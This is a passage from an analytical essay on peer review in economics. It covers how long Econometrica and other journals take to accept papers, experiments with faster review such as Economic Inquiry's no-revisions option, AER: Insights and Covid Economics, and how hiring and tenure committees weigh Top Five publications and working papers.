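More recent figures from *Econometrica* look similar. According to the Econometric Society's *Report of the Editors 2023–2024* (2025), papers accepted that year had spent an average of 9 months with the journal and 15 with their authors. For papers accepted in 2020–21, the averages were 7 and 17 months (Econometric Society 2024). Both total 24 months, close to the 26.3 that Ellison found for 1999.

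The average for 2023–24 combines two different groups. Twelve of the 67 accepted papers took five months or less, mostly with a single round of review, and no paper took between five and ten months. Perhaps some of the twelve were special cases, such as invited lectures or papers whose submission date had been reset. The other 55 must have averaged 28 or 29 months. A quarter of all the accepted papers took more than 35 months.

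Rejection is much faster. *Econometrica* made 42% of its decisions on new papers within a month, 68% within three months and 95% within six. A rejected paper therefore usually loses a few months at each journal, but the delays add up when authors try one journal after another. Hadavand and colleagues point out that many articles in lower-ranked journals were already rejected by one or more of the Top Five. Such an article may have waited the longest of all, even if the journal that accepted it was quick.

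*Econometrica* accepted about 6.8% of new submissions in 2023–24. The rate is 5.4% if all 1,234 recorded submissions are included, but about a fifth of those were papers that the journal had sent back over their formatting and counted again when they returned. Manusights' *American Economic Review Under Review*, a commercial guide for authors, gives second-hand figures for the *American Economic Review* in the 2025 reporting year. The journal received 2,114 new submissions and desk-rejected 39% of them. Another 54% of first decisions were rejections after refereeing, so only about 7% of submissions were not rejected at that stage. The other four journals had higher desk rejection rates when Hadavand and colleagues collected them: 43% at *Econometrica*, 55% at both the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, and 63% at the *Quarterly Journal*.

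These later figures also bear on Ellison's suggestion that working papers made journals less urgent. His data end just before economists began to circulate papers mainly on the web. If easy circulation makes journals slower, the web should have lengthened review much further after 1999. It did not at *Econometrica*, and the wider group of journals slowed only a little between 2012–13 and 2020.

Papers may still be getting longer, though, partly through supplements not included in page counts. The average *Econometrica* article had 14.8 pages in 1975, 31.1 in 1999 and 29 in 2024. But the journal's 69 articles in 2024 also came with 50 separate supplements averaging 19 pages each. Much of what Ellison calls r may now be in these supplements.

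### What the delay buys

Readers can get the results from the working paper during the two years they wait for a journal to certify it. Hadavand and colleagues argue that the delay still does harm, because university administrators and journalists give less credence to a paper that no journal has reviewed, and because there are too many working papers for anyone to keep up with. Review also takes time that economists could spend on new research. According to Ellison, many young economists reported spending as much time revising old papers as working on new ones.

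If all this work makes papers better, articles that went through more of it might have more influence. Hadavand and colleagues tested this by counting citations to the 241 articles up to 2020. The articles averaged about eight citations a year. Compared with articles accepted after two rounds, those with three rounds received 1.8 more citations a year and those with four received 4.0 more. These estimates control for the journal, the field, the authors' earlier citations and the months spent in review. Their standard errors are 1.0 and 2.2, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

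Among papers that went through the same number of rounds, extra time with the journal made no difference to citations, but each extra month with the authors was associated with 0.14 fewer citations a year (standard error 0.06). At that rate, a paper whose authors take six months longer over revisions gets about 0.8 fewer citations a year, or a tenth of the average. The pattern comes from empirical and other non-theoretical papers. Among theory papers, time with the authors made no difference.

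An editor can't ask for another round without adding months, however, so it is more useful to estimate the combined effect of the round and the added time. When Hadavand and colleagues do not control for months in review, they find weak evidence of a modest gain. Three rounds are associated with 1.3 more citations a year than two rounds (standard error 0.9), and four rounds with 2.3 more (standard error 1.6).

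A few heavily cited articles also raise the averages. For articles nearer the middle of the distribution, again holding the months constant, the gain is smaller but statistically firmer. Articles with three rounds receive 1.0 more citations a year than those with two, and articles with four rounds receive 1.3 more than those with two. A fourth round would add about 0.3 citations a year beyond the third, which is very little for another round of review.

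These numbers are hard to interpret causally. Editors may ask for more rounds on papers they find more promising, in which case the extra citations would come from the promise rather than the rounds. Weak papers may need longer revisions, which would make slow authors look worse than they are. Hadavand and colleagues don't find this second explanation credible, partly because the time a journal took to reach its first decision was almost unrelated to the time authors took on their first revision. That is weak evidence, since a referee can take just as long to read a good paper as a bad one. All 241 articles were also eventually accepted, so the sample leaves out authors who spent a year on a requested revision and were then rejected, and it can't be used to measure how much referees help by keeping bad papers out.

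Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they reflect attention, which depends on the topic, the size of the field and who the authors are. In this sample, theory papers received roughly half as many citations as comparable articles in other fields, which doesn't mean they were half as good. Hadavand and colleagues do cite a comparison of research assessments in which citations agreed closely with experts' ratings of individual papers. But experts who rate a published paper don't usually recheck its data, so ratings and citations could both fail to reflect the same errors.

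Adding the second city improved Lind's paper in a way that citations might not reflect. Suppose free bus passes raised attendance by four percentage points in the first city and by only one in the second. The published article would be more accurate than her working paper but probably less exciting, so it might well attract fewer citations. Judged by citations, the referee who asked for the second city would then have made the paper worse.

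A more direct method would be to have experts compare what authors first submitted with what the journal printed, without knowing which was which. Economics is well suited to this because its working paper series contain early versions of many published articles. According to Ellison, the editors of the *Journal of Political Economy* suggested a detailed comparison like this in their report for 1990. They believed that review usually improved papers significantly, but they wondered whether the results would lead editors to work faster or authors to be more patient.

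## Journals that tried to cut the delay

If revisions cause most of the delay, a journal could publish faster by not asking for them. Two economics journals and one pandemic paper series have tried versions of this.

### Economic Inquiry's yes-or-no option

Preston McAfee, who edited the general-interest journal *Economic Inquiry* in 2007, thought that referees had turned from evaluators into anonymous co-authors. His argument, reprinted in the journal's *No Revisions Policy*, was that authors sent in sloppy papers because they expected to have to rewrite them, and the sloppiness gave referees more to ask for. He let authors choose a "no revisions" option, under which the journal either accepts the paper as it stands or rejects it. Referees recommend one or the other and explain why. If they spot a small mistake in an accepted paper, the author can fix it but doesn't have to.

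The usual process remained the default. Some critics asked what would happen if every journal banned revisions. Econlib (2010) quotes McAfee's reply that this objection was like opposing Taco Bell because it would be bad if it were the only restaurant.

In *Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive (at the Margin)?*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2019) compared 160 no-revisions articles with 669 regular ones, all published between 2009 and 2018. They weren't entirely disinterested, since Wilson was the journal's paid editor, as Hadavand and colleagues disclosed in 2021.

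The no-revisions option saved time. Accepted papers on both tracks waited a median of 97 days for a first decision, but for no-revisions papers that decision was final. The slowest tenth of accepted papers took more than seven months to reach acceptance on the no-revisions track and more than 17 months on the regular track.

Referees' time is also expensive. Hadavand and colleagues estimate that economics journals receive up to 300,000 reports a year and that each takes about five hours. They value an hour at $35, or 60% of an assistant professor's hourly pay, as studies of unpaid time suggest. The total is about $52 million a year, or nearly $90 million at full pay. The no-revisions option would save only part of this, because it keeps the first round of refereeing, but it would also save some of authors' time, which the estimate leaves out.

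Hadavand and colleagues compared citations to see whether those later rounds improve papers. The average article in their sample received 1.25 citations a year. The table gives the difference in yearly citations between each group and regular articles that had more than one round of refereeing, with standard errors in brackets.

| Articles | No controls | Full controls |
|---|---|---|
| Regular track, refereed once | +0.19 (0.15) | +0.09 (0.12) |
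| No revisions | +0.64 (0.19) | +0.40 (0.17) |
| No revisions, adjusted for authors' choice of track | +2.61 (0.91) | −1.96 (1.14) |

Authors chose their own track, and the two groups differed. On published no-revisions articles, the most-cited author had an average of 508 citations from the previous six years, compared with 337 on the regular track. This makes the first two rows weaker evidence that extra rounds add nothing.

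The last row is an attempt to correct for this using the authors' career stage. Authors five to ten years past their PhD often have a tenure decision coming and need a quick answer. Papers with such an author had about a 25% chance of being submitted under the no-revisions option, compared with 15% for other papers. Hadavand and colleagues used this pattern, along with the seniority of the oldest author, to predict the choice of track, and then related citations to the prediction. The results range from a large gain to a loss bigger than the average article's total citation count, so they provide very little evidence about the option's effect. In their later paper, they concede that the career-stage measure was a weak predictor.

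Even with a better predictor, comparing published articles could miss the benefit of revision. If editors apply the same standard on both tracks, the published articles should be about equally good even if revision helps enormously, because the benefit would be that more papers meet the standard. Comparing papers that went through one round with those that went through several has the same problem. Hadavand and colleagues accept that papers with several rounds may have started out weaker and caught up, though they doubt it.

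Acceptance rates are therefore more informative. They were 15.9% for no-revisions papers and 14.9% for regular ones. Hadavand and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but with only about 1,100 no-revisions submissions it could easily be chance. Revisions ought to rescue some papers, so even equal rates count against them. But the no-revisions papers may have been better when submitted, and other journals had often refereed them already. In a survey of authors, published no-revisions papers had received an average of 3.6 reports elsewhere, compared with 3.0 for regular ones. The option may be fast partly because referees for other journals had already helped improve the papers.

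*Economic Inquiry* still offers the option and has also shortened its regular track. Its *Journal Policies* say that editors should ask for a revision only if they see a clear path to publication, and that most papers should get a final decision after one round of revision, occasionally two. The journal aims for a first decision within 60 days. It also keeps the submission fee when it desk-rejects a paper, so that editors have no financial reason to send hopeless papers to referees.

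### AER: Insights

The American Economic Association applied a similar idea to a whole journal. *AER: Insights*, which published its first issue in June 2019, takes papers of up to 7,000 words with at most five tables or figures. Its founding editor, Amy Finkelstein, said in the AEA's *AER: Insights Q&A* (2020) that she wanted papers as good and important as those in the *American Economic Review*.

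*AER: Insights* has no revise-and-resubmit. After refereeing, an editor either rejects the paper or accepts it on stated conditions, which authors usually have eight weeks to meet. The editor then normally decides without going back to the referees. In 2020 Finkelstein said that the conditions covered only exposition. The journal's current *Editorial Policy* also allows changes to the analysis, as long as there is little doubt that the authors can make them.

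*Report of the Editor* (Gentzkow, 2024) gives the average number of weeks from submission to acceptance. The last column is that total minus the other two stages, and it should mostly be time with the authors.

| Year of publication | Total | Editors and referees | Check of data and code | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 2022 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 2023 | 32 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
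| 2024 | 34 | 16 | 8 | 10 |

Even the longest of these averages is about eight months, a third of the recent average at *Econometrica*. Hadavand and colleagues report only four months for articles from 2020 and 2021, probably because they stop counting before the data check.

Nearly all the increase since 2021 came from editors and referees. The increase may not last, since most articles published in 2024 were submitted when decisions were unusually slow. For papers sent to referees, the median time to a decision was 45 days in 2019, 68 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, although the 2024 figure leaves out 54 papers that were still awaiting a decision. Editors also desk-rejected 52% of submissions in 2024, up from 38% the year before, which left referees with fewer papers.

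The journal received 705 submissions in the year to October 2024 and accepts about 5%, so it is roughly as selective as the Top Five. This is good evidence that a selective journal doesn't need two years, though it is weaker evidence about ordinary economics papers, which are much longer. Finkelstein also admitted that the journal sometimes has to reject papers that a revise-and-resubmit might have saved. Lind's paper on bus passes could have been one of them. Her referee wanted data from a second city, and nobody could have known what the data would show. An editor at *AER: Insights* would have had to accept the paper with one city or reject it.

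### Covid Economics

In spring 2020 even eight months was too long for research on the pandemic. On 7 May the economist John Cochrane (2020) explained in *Covid and economics publishing* why he wouldn't turn his pandemic model into a paper. Doing so would take at least a month of full-time work, then months of revisions. If he submitted it in July, he might still be waiting for a first review the following May, when an editor might well consider it economic history. The expected delay helped dissuade him from writing the paper at all. Hadavand and colleagues assume that delay deters almost nobody from submitting to the top journals, which may be true of papers already written but doesn't account for cases like his.

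Three hours after posting, Cochrane learned that the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network, had already launched a faster outlet, *Covid Economics: Vetted and Real-Time Papers*, at the end of March. Anyone could submit. Members of a large editorial board read each paper and accepted or rejected it within 48 hours, according to VoxEU's *Economics catching up with medicine and natural sciences*, which announced the series. A later description allows five days. Authors received an e-mail from the editor, Charles Wyplosz, but no referee reports, and they could not revise and resubmit.

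Vetting therefore meant that an expert had read the paper quickly and judged it sound and relevant. CEPR called the papers preprints, left authors free to submit them elsewhere, and listed in each issue the journals that had agreed to consider revised versions. The series therefore belonged to the first tier, although CEPR screened individual papers and not, as the NBER does, their authors.

CEPR's *Covid economics* (2020) received 60 submissions in its first two weeks, according to the Economics Observatory. After 14 weeks, it had published about 240 papers in 36 issues, according to Le Monde's *Comment les économistes ont contribué à la recherche* (2020). It ended with issue 83 on 2 July 2021. Bruno Ventelou gives an average of six or seven papers an issue for the first year. At that rate, the total would be between 500 and 580.

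There seems to be no published count of how many *Covid Economics* papers later reached journals. At least one, a paper on optimal lockdowns by Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Francesco Lippi from the issue of 6 May 2020, came out in a leading journal, *AER: Insights*, in September 2021. Scimex's *Around half of COVID-19 preprint papers end up being published* reports that 52% of the Covid preprints posted on the medical server medRxiv in 2020 were in journals by October 2022. Pandemic papers dated quickly, so the rate for *Covid Economics* could well be below the roughly three-quarters that is usual for economics working papers.

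It is also unclear how many mistakes the vetting caught without knowing what the editors rejected and why. The series shows that economists could vet papers quickly for 15 months, but they did so in an emergency. Editors who will read a paper on lockdowns over a weekend may not do the same for one on a less urgent topic.

### Saving time without dropping revisions

Most of the proposals that Hadavand and colleagues make in their 2022 paper would keep revisions but waste less time on them.

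When a journal rejects a paper, its author could send the referee reports to the next journal. This should help when the first journal found the paper sound but not important enough. The American Economic Association's field journals already allow it. At one of them, the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, 26 of the 80 articles published in 2020 and 2021 had arrived with earlier reports, nearly all from the *American Economic Review*. On average, the journal accepted these articles five months sooner than the others. Not all of the difference is due to the reports, because authors are more likely to attach favourable ones.

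Hadavand and colleagues also propose giving authors six months to revise. The *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* asks for this but doesn't enforce it. Its median time to acceptance in 2020 was 10 months, compared with 12 to 19 at six other specialist journals, though the shorter time could reflect the field's habits as much as the request. A deadline would also have been hard on Lind, who needed eight months to get the second city's data. Editors could grant extensions in cases like hers and still stop authors from putting off revisions. One author waited 18 months to return a paper to a Top Five journal. By then the journal had a new editor, who had no interest in the topic and quickly rejected the paper.

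One proposal is to give referees three months, after which the editor would replace them. One of the Top Five economics journals already does this. The rule would affect few referees, since almost two-thirds of those asked agree and report within three months. Hadavand and colleagues doubt that paying referees makes much difference. But after an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor concluded that shorter deadlines, cash and social incentives together could greatly improve refereeing, according to VoxEU's summary. Some alignment venues are also trying paid, fast review.

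Journals would allow at most two revisions, the second only for tidying up. Editors would have to decide early whether a paper could succeed.

Software may take over some of the checking. In August 2026, Rousseau told members of the American Economic Association that its journals would use an AI tool called Refine to look for technical mistakes (*Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, 2026). Editors will use it on papers that have received a revise-and-resubmit or may soon get one, and authors can ignore suggestions they don't find useful. The tool could find errors that referees miss, but it won't shorten review unless editors ask referees to do less.

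### Why most journals still ask for revisions

Revisions may be worth more at some journals than at others. Extra rounds had no visible benefit at *Economic Inquiry* but were associated with slightly more citations at the Top Five. Hadavand and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, or that the top journals have better referees, especially in later rounds. A commenter on Cochrane's post argued that slowness is part of why review in economics improves papers. In the commenter's experience, referees in medicine and natural science catch only obvious mistakes. There isn't much evidence for either view, but an editor who agrees with the commenter has a good reason not to copy *Nature*.

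Hadavand and colleagues mostly blame editors, who they say let the profession fall into a "low-level equilibrium trap", in which everyone is worse off but nobody has much reason to change first. They point out that most of the Top Five pay their editors, in one case $51,500 a year, and that it is fair to ask them to use more judgement. But if Hadavand and colleagues are right that delay drives few authors away, a slow top journal loses almost nothing. The delay mainly hurts authors, particularly young ones, and readers who wait for a certified version.

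Authors are part of the explanation too. When *Economic Inquiry* offered a no-revisions option, authors chose it for only about 19% of submissions. The regular track must have benefited from being the default. It also gives authors another chance, because a referee who dislikes the first version may accept the second. For someone who needs the publication, that chance can be worth waiting an extra year.

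## What hiring and tenure committees count

How much an economist needs journal acceptances depends on their career stage. Lind got her first job with a paper that no journal had accepted. She will probably need several accepted articles to keep that job, preferably in journals that the whole profession recognizes.

### The first job

US universities hire new economics PhDs on a common timetable. According to *A Guide and Advice for Economists on the U.S. Junior Academic Job Market* (Cawley, 2016), most candidates applied between October and December, had first interviews at the profession's annual meetings in early January, and visited campuses between January and March. *What Happens in the Econ Job Market* reports that most applications include a CV, the job market paper and three reference letters. On a campus visit the candidate gives a job talk, a 90-minute seminar on the job market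 paper.

Cawley, an economist at Cornell, tells candidates that the paper and how well they present it matter most. Their advisors' recommendations also count for a lot, and letters from senior professors count more than letters from junior ones.

In a survey of candidates on the job market from 2007 to 2010, 73% had no journal article, 16% had one and 11% had two or more. Respondents still averaged 5.7 campus visits and 2.9 job offers, and 92% had accepted a job by the end of the summer. Only about half of the candidates responded, so these averages may be too high.

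David McKenzie found much the same more than a decade later, in the World Bank's *What is the profile of leading development economists on the PhD job market?* He looked at 46 development economists from 15 top US programs, and at 31 candidates the Bank's research group had picked to interview. The most common profile was two papers, no publications and no R&Rs. About a third had published something, and around 10% had an R&R. These are small samples from one branch of economics, but they don't suggest that students now need a publication to compete.

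Marginal Revolution's *Is the economics job market worth it?* (2014), summarizing the 2007–2010 survey, reports that candidates with more publications got more offers. Some of that must be because people who publish early also tend to have better job market papers. According to Cawley, an article in a good general journal or a top field journal is rare enough to make a candidate stand out, and an accepted article counts as much as a printed one. An invitation to revise and resubmit is promising but weaker. Listing a paper as "under review" doesn't help, since anyone can submit a paper.

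### Why a department can judge an unpublished paper

A hiring department can do much of a journal's work itself because it has only a few finalists, each with one main paper. Its members read the paper and then question the author in person. A referee who doubts that Lind has separated the effect of the bus passes from that of the new schools puts this in a report and may wait months for an answer, while someone at her job talk can get an answer in a minute and then ask a harder question. The audience also sees how she thinks about a problem she hasn't prepared for, which journal review can't show.

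It is usually clear whose work a job market paper is. In McKenzie's two samples, 65% and 74% of these papers had a single author, and no candidate had written one with an advisor. Recommendation letters come from people who have watched the candidate work for years, although advisors want their students to do well.

One good paper is still a weak basis for predicting a career. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a study of the market for research assistants who hope to enter a PhD program, cites Conley and Önder's (2014) finding that six years after the PhD, the median graduate of even a top-ten economics department had published close to zero articles, measured in *American Economic Review* equivalents. The study treats this as evidence that PhD programs struggle to identify talent. That seems too strong, because many graduates take jobs where nobody expects them to publish. But plenty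 of promising students clearly don't become productive academic researchers.

A department can take that risk because the first appointment is temporary. If Lind's later work disappoints, the university can let her go after six years. Tenure removes that option, so departments ask for more evidence before granting it. Most alignment employers don't offer tenure, so they never make this second decision.

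### Tenure at 35 departments

The most detailed evidence on that decision comes from Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*. They followed roughly 866 economists hired into tenure-track jobs by 35 leading US departments between 1996 and 2010. They identified the hires from archived department web pages and took most job histories from CVs.

Departments rarely announce that they have refused someone tenure, so Heckman and Moktan had to infer many decisions. Their *Online Appendix for Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (2019) describes seven ways of doing this. Some CVs give the date of tenure, 17 of the departments announce it publicly, and at eight the title of associate professor shows whether someone has tenure. In other cases they relied on assumptions, for example that an associate professor who left for a lower-ranked department after six to eight years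 might not have received tenure. The methods they consider reliable could classify every associate professor at 20 departments, but only 56% at Columbia and 32% at Yale.

The table shows how first jobs ended, as percentages of the people hired.

| Department's rank | Tenured | Left for a lower-ranked department | Left for a similar one | Left for a higher-ranked one | Left academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
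| 1–5 | 26 | 46 | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| 6–15 | 30 | 40 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| 16–25 | 27 | 31 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| 26–35 | 31 | 33 | 6 | 15 | 14 |

Only about three in ten got tenure where they started. Not everyone who left had been refused tenure, since some left early or had better offers. About half of those who took a second tenure-track job got tenure there, or about a third if that job was at a top-five department.

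Heckman and Moktan then estimated how the chance of tenure in the first job changed with the number of articles someone had in the Top Five and in other groups of journals. Top Five articles raised the chance greatly, and articles elsewhere raised it much less. The result held when they looked only at the first seven years.

They also estimated the rate of tenure, which is the chance that someone without tenure gets it in a given year. *Publishing and promotion in economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2018), a column on the first version of the study, reported that the rate was 370% higher for people with three Top Five articles than for people with similar numbers of articles in other journals. A revised version of the study lowered the figure to 310%, so anyone who cites the working paper may be citing an outdated figure.

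A rate 310% higher is 4.1 times as high, but this doesn't make tenure 4.1 times as likely. Suppose a share $p$ of the people with three articles in other journals would get tenure by some deadline. If the rate is 4.1 times as high throughout, the share among people with three Top Five articles is

$$1-(1-p)^{4.1}$$

This comes to 35% if $p$ is 10%, 60% if $p$ is 20%, and 77% if $p$ is 30%. These values of $p$ are only illustrations, but for any of them the gap is large enough to decide many careers.

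### Whether the journal's name matters in itself

People with three Top Five articles may have written better papers, which a committee could have discovered by reading them. To separate the effect of the journal's name from that of the paper's quality, Heckman and Moktan asked assistant and associate professors at the top 50 US departments to imagine two candidates with the same number of articles of the same quality. One had published in the Top Five and the other elsewhere. If the journal's name didn't matter, each candidate should win half the time. Respondents in the top ten departments gave the Top Five candidate an 89% chance of winning on average, and those in lower-ranked departments gave a slightly higher chance.

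Respondents also ranked eight possible influences on tenure and promotion, and on average put Top Five articles first. These are junior economists' beliefs about decisions many of them had never taken part in, so they could be exaggerated. It is also hard to imagine two papers being of equal quality when one was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. But the beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because young economists use them to choose what to work on and where to submit it.

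### The case against counting Top Five articles

Heckman and Moktan object that the Top Five label is a poor guide to any single article. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* is outside the Top Five, but its median article was cited more often than 38% of Top Five articles, and more often than the median article in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies* combined. Nine journals outside the Top Five published nearly 30% of the most-cited 1% of articles that appeared in 25 leading journals from 2000 to 2010.

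Heckman and Moktan also think the label distorts research. If a few editors control the articles that lead to tenure, young economists have a reason to write for the tastes of those editors, some of whom stay for many years. Extending a known result is safer than trying something new, because referees find extensions easier to judge. Editors also tend to choose papers by people they know. That could be favouritism, or knowing the authors could help editors find good papers. Heckman and Moktan concede that the evidence, although inconclusive, leans towards the second explanation.

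One proposal is for departments to read a candidate's papers closely, including unpublished ones, and disregard where the papers were published. Departments would then judge tenure cases much as they already judge job candidates. A more radical proposal would move publication to open online archives, where readers would review papers in public.

### The case for counting them

Judging candidates by reading their work is much harder at tenure than at hiring. Lind had one job market paper, and her future colleagues could spend an afternoon on it. Her tenure file might contain eight papers, some on subjects that only one colleague understands, and that colleague may be her coauthor. After years in the department, she also has friends there, and perhaps enemies. Deans and university committees usually have to approve the decision too, and most of them can't judge economics papers.

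A Top Five acceptance is a judgment by specialists outside the department who have no obvious stake in its tenure decision. Every candidate also faces roughly the same test. A committee can't wait for citations, since an article accepted in Lind's fifth year will have hardly any when she comes up for tenure.

The overlap in citations is also less damaging than it first appears. If the median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* has more citations than 38% of Top Five articles, then about 62% of them have more. Hadavand and colleagues call it arguably the most cited general journal outside the Top Five, so most others would probably do worse.

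*Merit or networks?* (Li, 2026) offers evidence for both sides, using 6,208 NBER working papers from 2010 to 2015. Li had a language model grade a short summary of each paper's idea without seeing the authors' names. A separate score covered how well the authors carried it out, including methods, robustness checks and writing. Li also measured the authors' connections, for example to editors and prestigious institutions, using only information from before the paper came out.

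Papers that reached the Top Five had better ideas by this measure, with an average grade of 3.36, compared with 2.85 for papers that Li couldn't match to any journal on the list. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations. But the model was trained partly on journals' past decisions, so its grades must partly reflect the journals' preferences. To guard against this, Li also used ratings from a general-purpose model without that training.

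Connections also mattered. Among papers whose ideas the model graded only fair, 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached the Top Five, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors. The next table shows how much connections contributed to the variation Li could explain.

| Outcome | Share due to connections |
|---|---|
| Published in any listed journal | 15% |
| Published in a top field journal or the Top Five | 24% |
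| Published in the Top Five | 39% |

For the middle outcome, execution accounted for the largest share, at 37%, and the grade for the idea accounted for 16%. Connected authors may write better papers in ways that neither score measures, so some of the 39% may not be favouritism. But the Top Five label seems to depend most on connections where committees give it the most weight.

Of the papers with the top 1% of idea grades, 57% reached the Top Five, but 17.5% didn't appear in any journal on Li's list. A tenure candidate has only a handful of papers, so bad luck with one or two can change the whole record.

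All this makes publication in a Top Five journal reasonable evidence that a paper is good. But it doesn't justify giving one of two candidates an 89% chance when their papers are equally good, because a committee that already knows the papers' quality should learn little more from the journal's name.

### R&Rs and working papers at tenure

Many junior economists approach tenure with one or two accepted articles and several papers at earlier stages. Economists disagree about how much the unaccepted papers count. In *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, Lusher and colleagues write that hiring and promotion decisions can hinge on someone's "pipeline" of working papers. Hadavand and colleagues write that, in their own experience, departments heavily discount invitations to revise and resubmit (R&Rs). They think a cautious institution would be unlikely to grant tenure or make a job offer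 because of an R&R, since many papers that get one from a top journal never appear there.

If both are right, a working paper that no journal has reviewed can decide a promotion, while one that a journal has encouraged counts for little. Neither group tested its claim. Written tenure guidelines that could settle this are hard to find. The closest thing is a comment by the chair of the University of Chicago's economics department in the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon. He said that many departments use numerical formulas weighted towards the Top Five, and he argued against relying on them. Such a formula would give a working paper no points, though a committee might still consider more than the formula.

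Part of the disagreement disappears when we separate hiring from tenure. Lusher and colleagues are right about first jobs, which most candidates get with only working papers. Hadavand and colleagues were writing mainly about young scholars seeking tenure and senior scholars seeking new posts.

A tenure committee may also use accepted articles to judge whether a candidate has met the department's standard, and working papers to guess whether the candidate will keep producing research once the university can no longer dismiss them. Suppose Lind has three well-placed articles and nothing in progress. Her colleagues might worry that she has run out of ideas, and two strong working papers could reassure them. But if she had no acceptances, she would probably be denied tenure even with five working papers, including those two.

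On this account, a pipeline can decide a borderline case but can't replace a record of acceptances. Heckman and Moktan recommend that departments start giving serious consideration to unpublished work, which suggests that most departments don't already do so.

### Six years, less two

If committees count acceptances, slow journals use up much of the tenure clock. Lind started work in September 2019 with a six-year clock. The university needs time to collect outside letters and hold meetings, so suppose her file closes after five years, at month 60.

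Suppose also that the journal that finally accepts a paper takes 24 months, close to the recent average at *Econometrica*, and that each earlier rejection adds six months, four for the journal's decision and two for revising the paper before trying elsewhere. The last column uses 50 months instead of 24, because one in ten articles at leading economics journals in 2020 took more than 50 months.

| Earlier rejections | First submission to acceptance | Latest first submission | Latest first submission if the paper is slow |
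|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | Month 36 | Month 10 |
| One | 30 months | Month 30 | Month 4 |
| Two | 36 months | Month 24 | Two months before the job starts |

Lind submitted her bus pass paper in her first month and had an acceptance by month 26, even with a desk rejection, so it was accepted in time for the committee. Her next project is more likely to miss the committee's meeting. If she begins it when she arrives and needs two years to produce a full draft, she can submit it at month 24 and still have time for two rejections. If she begins it a year later, she has enough time only if the first journal accepts it. Anything she begins after her first year will probably still be a working paper when the committee meets.

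Two rejections is also an optimistic assumption for someone aiming at the Top Five journals, which accept about 6% of submissions. A paper with an independent 6% chance at each of three journals has only about a 17% chance of being accepted by one of them. A strong young economist's paper has a better chance than the average submission, but probably still not a good one. Each rejection also leaves less time to try field journals, which might have accepted the paper sooner. So Lind has to decide how long to keep trying for the journals that count most.

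In the early 1970s, when acceptance took about nine months at most, a tenure candidate could have submitted a paper as late as month 51 and still had it count. On the same tenure clock today, she would have to submit it 15 months earlier.

Some universities have changed the tenure clock. According to Lusher and colleagues, it can be as short as five years, which would move every date in the table a year earlier. Heckman and Moktan assume an average of eight years at their 35 departments, which would move every date two years later. At most of these departments, though, people who got tenure in their first job did so after five or six years on average.

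A longer tenure clock makes up for waiting but doesn't give authors back the time they spend on revisions. Hadavand and colleagues cite research by Conley and coauthors (2013) as evidence that slow publishing reduces how much economists publish. Waiting alone needn't do that, because an author can work on something else while referees read, but revising leaves less time for new papers. A tenure standard that made sense for people who revised once or not at all is harder to meet for people who revise two or three times.

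### Whether the delay is longer for women

Delay would also be unfair if it fell more heavily on some authors. Alexander, Gorelkina and colleagues (2021), in *Gender and the time cost of peer review*, studied 2,359 papers accepted by the field journal *Energy Economics*, whose referees could see the authors' names. The corresponding author, who handles the submission, was a woman on 343 of the papers.

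In each round, referees took four to ten days longer to review women's papers than men's papers of similar quality, and were slightly less likely to recommend acceptance. Women's papers went through about 0.1 more rounds, and women took 11 to 31 days longer on each revision. In total, their papers took one to two months longer. At 32 other economics and finance journals, the gap was 18 to 29 days.

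The gap may be wider at the top journals. Erin Hengel, one of the coauthors, found in separate 2022 research that women's papers at two leading general journals spent three to six months longer in review than comparable papers by men. If the first journal accepts the paper, a gap of that size means a woman would have to submit by about month 30 to 33, while a man could wait until month 36.

Alexander and colleagues calculate that a woman who publishes ten papers will have spent 6 to 20 months longer under review than a comparable man. That total overstates the effect on tenure. Papers can be under review at the same time, so ten delays of a month don't push the last acceptance back by ten months, and a junior economist has far fewer than ten papers to finish. For tenure, the delay to each paper matters more than the sum. A delay of one or two months will change the outcome only for someone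 with a paper close to acceptance when the tenure file closes. A delay of three to six months at a Top Five journal would affect many more people.

The comparisons depend on how well Alexander and colleagues measure quality, which they do mainly through citations. If women's papers are cited less than they deserve, the true gap is larger than the estimate. The study also covers only accepted papers. If journals rejected men's papers more often, men might lose as much time overall by trying more journals, although the evidence the study cites suggests that this doesn't happen. The time authors take to revise their papers is the hardest part to interpret, because women may have less time for research if they do more childcare, teaching or committee work.

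The gaps shrank, and eventually disappeared, as a referee reviewed more papers for the journal. Alexander and colleagues think that inexperienced referees are less sure what the journal wants and treat women's papers as riskier, so they ask for more. This fits the data better than a fixed dislike of women's work, which shouldn't fade with practice. It also suggests a simple remedy: editors could send more of women's papers to experienced referees. They would need enough of those referees, and a new journal starts with none who know its standards.

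## Two working papers that failed checks after they became influential

Even experienced referees rarely rerun an author's analysis, and they usually assume that the data exist, so they can easily miss faults like those in two famous working papers. One contained a spreadsheet mistake and some questionable choices of data. In the other, the author appears to have made up the whole study.

### Reinhart and Rogoff on public debt

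In January 2010 the NBER, which doesn't review its working papers, issued *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010). The paper sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Economic growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% in the group above 90%.

The result spread quickly. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote about it in the *Financial Times* on 28 January, and Reinhart testified to the US Senate Budget Committee on 9 February. In May the paper came out in the *American Economic Review*'s Papers and Proceedings issue, which prints short papers from the profession's annual meeting. Few politicians would have known that these papers don't go through the journal's usual refereeing.

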